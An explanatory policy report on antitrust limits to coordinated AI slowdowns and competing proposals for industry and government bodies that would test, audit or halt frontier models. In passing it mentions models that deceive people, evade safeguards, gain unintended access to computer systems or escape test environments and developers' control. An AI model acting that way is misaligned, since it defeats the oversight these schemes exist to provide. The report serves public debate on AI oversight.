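The legal risk of companies holding back models depends on who makes the decision. Felstead considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other companies then pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small. If they sign an agreement to pause, a court could treat it as illegal per se. Each company could instead contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than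 a joint agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

A company's promise to pause only if its rivals do solves part of the race problem but creates a legal problem. Felstead notes that commitment, verification and penalties in these designs would make a pause more likely to work, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

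### Two proposals for a joint limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards could be lawful if the companies wrote them through an open process, but the limits come much closer to an agreement on output. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

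On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public response as acceptance. It cites public statements and press reports but no internal documents, and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

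The consumers will have difficulty proving an agreement, because a company can say in public that the industry should slow down without agreeing with its rivals to do so, and each company could have its own reasons for caution. But the complaint also relies on OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If those discussions covered the timing of models, documents from them could be much stronger evidence than the essay.

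Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal in November. He wants companies to agree on a first limit on capability and on the progress in understanding and monitoring AI that they must make before exceeding it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

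perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

Developers can measure perplexity repeatedly during training, without anyone having to think of the right dangerous task to test. But a fair comparison requires testing every model on the same text and adjusting for the different ways that models divide text into tokens. A model that has already seen the text will also do better than it should. A neutral tester with a secret collection of text could solve many of these problems.

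A harder problem is that a model can become more capable without a better perplexity score. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* notes that reasoning techniques can have this effect, and reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity does not directly track the tasks people care about. Companies could keep to the limit and still improve their models by putting more effort into these techniques, so there is good reason to use other measurements as well, as Pachocki proposes.

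Competition law would treat a floor on perplexity as an agreement not to improve a product beyond a certain point. The European carmakers made a similar agreement, but Pachocki's limit has a safety purpose and a condition for lifting it. The effect would depend on where the limit was set. If nobody expected to reach it for years, it would barely restrict competition, but it would also do little to prevent danger. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki gave neither a number nor a starting date.

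Altman supported the idea and said that discussing it could further the goals of the White House accord. The accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but it is voluntary, so they could not argue that the law required them to limit their models.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, thought the companies didn't need a waiver to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

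Current and former antitrust officials have mostly opposed an exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving his personal opinion.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier company with a concern.
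- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Lehane and the officials are probably right about incident reports and other technical information. Amodei has the better argument about limits on the pace of development, because the officials gave assurances about safety cooperation in general but did not say that rivals may jointly slow their products.

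Companies also lack up-to-date guidance. In December 2024, the DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began consulting on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral. In September, the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can ask the DOJ whether it would challenge a planned agreement.

New guidance would help with borderline cases, such as an agreement to use the same test before release. But it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so it could not have prevented the consumers' suit. Only Congress could reliably protect an agreement among companies to limit training. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. They could start with that work while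 Congress decides whether to protect other agreements.

### Whether a safety body would entrench incumbents

Critics say a body run by today's leading companies would protect them from competition. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators voluntarily and then ask governments to impose them on competitors. It also cites the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which people with a moral case for a rule and people who profit from it both support it.

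Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. For example, audits and tests costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earned $50 billion and 4% at one that earned $500 million. Townhall prefers product liability, whose cost rises with the harm a product does.

The cost of audits matters less if the rules cover only frontier developers, which can spend billions of dollars on chips. A more serious danger is a standard that suits the founders' business model. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude open weights, just as the electrical code excluded plastic conduit. There may be a good safety case for such a rule, but companies that sell access to closed models should not be the ones to decide it.

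A joint limit on capability would have mixed effects on competition. The leading companies would reach the limit first, so those behind them could catch up. But a newcomer couldn't overtake the leaders with a much better model, so the leaders could keep their customers, brands and computing power without having to improve their models as quickly.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with these companies, so it also has an interest in the argument. That interest doesn't make him wrong, and it is a good reason to give companies outside the founding group a say.

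### Rules that would keep the body open

The body could reduce the danger of entrenchment with four rules, which would also help it in court:

- Open membership. Any developer that meets published conditions can join, and others can take the tests without joining. No group of companies can hold a majority of the votes or pack a meeting, as the conduit makers did.
- Published criteria. The body explains what each test measures and why the pass mark is where it is. It can keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.
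- Appeal. A developer that fails receives the reasons and can take the decision to people who work for neither the body nor a competitor. Silver had no such chance, and in the boiler case it would have helped to separate the people who interpreted the code from those who profited from the answer.
- Public supervision. A government agency approves the rules and can reject one that excludes competitors without a good safety reason.

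The first three rules would make common tests much safer legally, but they would not protect a joint limit on training, because even a limit set through an open and fair procedure can be an agreement among rivals not to improve their products. The fourth rule could protect a joint limit only if Congress gave the agency authority over such limits and the agency used that authority.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust law, even if they expect to profit from it. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when his principles for legislation included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people). A law could bind companies that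 would never join a voluntary agreement. It could also legally entrench incumbents, so Congress would need to hear from their competitors and independent experts before setting the limit.

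## The industry bodies proposed for frontier AI

American AI companies have two joint safety schemes in operation: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Neither includes penalties for broken promises. Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in a similar government plan, which stalled. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, no reliable report had confirmed its launch.

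### The Frontier Model Forum

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its staff publish reports on testing and security, and some members have agreed to warn one another about vulnerabilities and threats. The forum does not inspect companies or decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A member that ignored its advice would not face a fine, and no public agency can overrule the forum.

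Three of the forum's four founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now want a second body. They founded the forum with Microsoft in 2023, and presumably think an association for sharing research can't also enforce standards. One person who had worked with the forum doubted that a new body would solve the problem. According to 李, this person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

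### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body like FINRA, under federal oversight. It would write the tests for frontier models and, where national security is at stake, run them with federal agencies and the US National Labs. The body would probably get most of its money from industry, because it would need a lot of computing power and salaries that could attract leading engineers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis does not say how many seats they would have.

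A model would count as frontier if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks the body chose and kept up to date. Unlike a threshold based on training compute, this would cover a small model that was unusually capable. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. They would develop the first tests with the companies and later write their own secret ones, so that the companies could not train their models to pass them.

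Companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, until the tests had proved effective. After that, a company that refused to take part could lose access to the American market. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective. If the companies had a say in that decision, they could keep the scheme voluntary for years.

A 30-day review is also long compared with the industry's current pace of releases. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, or about one every 19 days. If each had needed a full 30-day review, the testers would have had one or two OpenAI models to examine at any time, as well as other developers' models.

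A more serious weakness is that a review before release comes too late to prevent incidents during training or internal use, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became great enough, which could help with risks that arise before release. But this is the power most likely to break competition law unless Congress authorises it.

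### Why the government's version stalled

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body based on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials even drafted an executive order.

Accounts of why the plan stalled differ slightly. 李 reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan reports that the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration. Both are probably right, since officials were already divided. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described the administration as championing deregulation in public while privately admitting that it could not leave the industry entirely alone.

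The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the stronger plan, later signed the weaker accord, which has no penalties.

Officials were also working on a framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the list of risks or the pass mark. Without those, the public cannot tell what passing means.

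### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
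- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some of the planners doubted that it had enough resources. The planners also had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

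The people under discussion for the top posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, were possible scientific advisers. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would need to stay out of some decisions because METR works inside OpenAI and Christiano helps govern it. Any AI standards body will have similar conflicts of interest while so few people can do the work.

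The founders based their plan on FINRA, but membership would be voluntary and no public agency would oversee the authority. An AI company could resign from the authority and keep selling its models. The founders have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

The authority could still be useful. If it stated exactly what companies had to do to keep their promises, auditors would have a firmer standard than each company's own safety framework. It could also choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, although no report says this is the plan. Its standards might later become law, as voluntary rules for the electric grid did after the 2003 blackout.

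### The White House accord

The accord fills one page and creates no new organisation. It is a joint code, so each company carries out the promises for itself. National Law Review describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
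2. An internal team. Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board, which oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers more of a company's work than Hassabis's plan, because its controls apply during training. But it leaves nearly all the details to the companies. They choose their own auditors, and the accord does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what tests to run or whether anyone must publish the results. It also does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn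 the four steps into law over time.

The government and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. The table follows the White House statement, as CNA quotes it.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

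Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". This is fair, because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But the deadlines mostly cover preparation, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is no date for finishing an audit. The board committees also have the same deadline to meet as companies have for the minimum standards. Their first reviews may therefore have no completed audit to consider and little evidence of how the standards work in practice.

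Faisal, who writes for a small technology site, also reports that the government will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. If so, the forum will need to accommodate companies outside it, because Nvidia and xAI were not members in 2025.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials, oversees the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, helps run a working group on the accord. Another leader is building a system for companies to warn the government about hacks and other problems.

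The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late reports or a failure to fix problems. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

### The case for the accord

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the accord qualified support. It thinks a voluntary scheme can change with the technology and avoid the usual problems of detailed regulation. It also argues that the promises are more enforceable than they look, because the FTC could act against a company that publicly made and then broke them. Audit records could also help a court decide whether negligence caused an accident.

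The FTC argument is weaker than it sounds because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception, and it would be hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by missing a meeting it had only promised to "aim" for. In Cato's favour, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's four leaders, so he should know which companies have fallen behind.

Cato also favors letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing. The Gujarat experiment supports Cato's position on licensing, since certified auditors there still filed false reports, but it counts against letting a company choose its own auditor.

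Cato has its own reservations about the accord. A new developer that never signed it might ignore it, and smaller companies had no part in writing rules that could eventually bind them. The accord also sets no limits on the government, and Cato fears that officials could punish a company through unrelated powers, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Published penalties would protect companies from such treatment and give the public more reason to expect enforcement.

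### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government checks the regulators' results and can withdraw their licences.

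Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would not have to write detailed technical rules. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could choose the most lenient credit rating agency. The government could prevent this by withdrawing the licences of lenient regulators, but it would first have to identify them.

Catastrophes are too rare to provide that information. Suppose that each company under a strict regulator has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each company under a lenient one has a 1% chance. If each regulator oversees five companies for ten years, the chance that it has a perfect record is

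strict: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%
lenient: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

The lenient regulator will probably finish the decade without a catastrophe, even though its clients are ten times as dangerous. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by more common events, such as models escaping from test environments, and by unannounced checks of their work.

California's SB 813 comes close to this idea. The state will recognise private verifiers, but developers do not have to use them. Hadfield was among the experts who advised on recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and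 limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

Those changes are only recommendations so far, but they would give California the compulsory oversight and government backing that SB 813 lacks. State standards would also avoid a weakness of Responsible Care, which let each chemical company set its own targets.

### Who could stop a model

The leaders of the three companies behind the planned authority have proposed different ways to stop a dangerous model, according to Axios. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the start. Altman prefers a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

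Anthropic has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill's rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and would have to tell the department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

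The draft gives the government less power than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend it. To be stopped, the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

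Going through a judge would protect companies from the arbitrary action that Cato fears. But the department would need to gather evidence quickly, and the company would hold most of it. The registered evaluators could help if they had access to internal records. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which might include the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

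Amodei and Altman have both said voluntary measures are not enough on their own. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for laws to slow AI development. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards.

### Five design questions

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think that a body like FINRA could work for AI. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They say the design has to settle five questions:

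- Independence. Companies that pay for a body may influence it. Even a board with a majority of public members can drift away from the public's priorities as those members acquire conflicts of interest.
- National security. Test results could themselves be sensitive, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a major target for spies.
- Legitimacy. Other countries may not accept standards from an American body funded by industry. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
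- Access and talent. Evaluators now see what each company allows them to see, one release at a time, and most of the people who can test frontier models work in the private sector.
- Measurement. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can become outdated when the model changes.

The first recommendation is to separate the work of writing standards, building test equipment and evaluating models. Companies could pay for shared test equipment but would not fund decisions about what counts as safe. This would make it easier to set standards that protect the public as well as the industry. Companies would still have some influence, because the people writing the standards would need advice from company engineers.

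Evaluators could partly solve the espionage problem by testing models on the companies' own machines, so that no single organisation held copies of all of them. The evaluators would still need their own test software and enough control over the machines to trust the results.

The accord leaves most of these questions open, and the planned standards authority has not yet answered them publicly. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy don't regard the open questions as a reason to delay. A practical reason to settle them early is that keeping company money out of standard-setting from the start would be easier than replacing it after a body had hired staff and come to depend on its founders.

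### Objections to self-regulation

Some critics think the industry should not oversee itself at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler stresses the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. He is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. His concern applies even to a well-run industry body, because its members have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people.

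About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October that called voluntary commitments insufficient. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can hack and to keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually become public. Until stronger oversight exists, they want companies to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first.

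Disconnecting models from the internet during tests would probably have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins, including the one that followed when Meta accidentally granted internet access. But developers would learn less about how a model behaves online, where many customers will use it. They could begin with a simulated internet and allow real connections later, under close supervision.

The register would be cheaper and deserves wider support. Google waited four months to disclose its incidents, and a shared record would help other companies learn from such incidents sooner. But an international body would need governments to make reporting compulsory, and some officials see no need for such a body. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

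### How the schemes compare

Only Anthropic's draft bill and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would bind unwilling companies, and neither is law. The table also includes California's SB 813, which is law, but participation is voluntary.

| Scheme | Membership | Access | Auditor independence | Penalties | Government backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Information that members share | No audits | None | None |
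| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary, then compulsory for the US market | Models up to 30 days before release | The body tests models, mostly with industry money | None at first, then exclusion from the market | Federal oversight |
| Treasury-backed plan (stalled) | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | Terms not public | SEC, according to press reports |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Voluntary, terms unsettled | Unsettled | It would certify auditors, but their funding is unsettled | Not announced | None |
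| White House accord | Voluntary, six companies | Each company agrees terms with its auditor | The company chooses the auditor | None | A task force, with no legal power to enforce the accord |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Each company agrees terms with its verifier | The state recognises verifiers, and companies may pay them | None for staying out | The state sets the criteria for verifiers |
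| Anthropic's draft bill | Compulsory for the largest developers | Regular reviews of developers and models | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | A judge could halt a model | The Commerce Department, through the courts |
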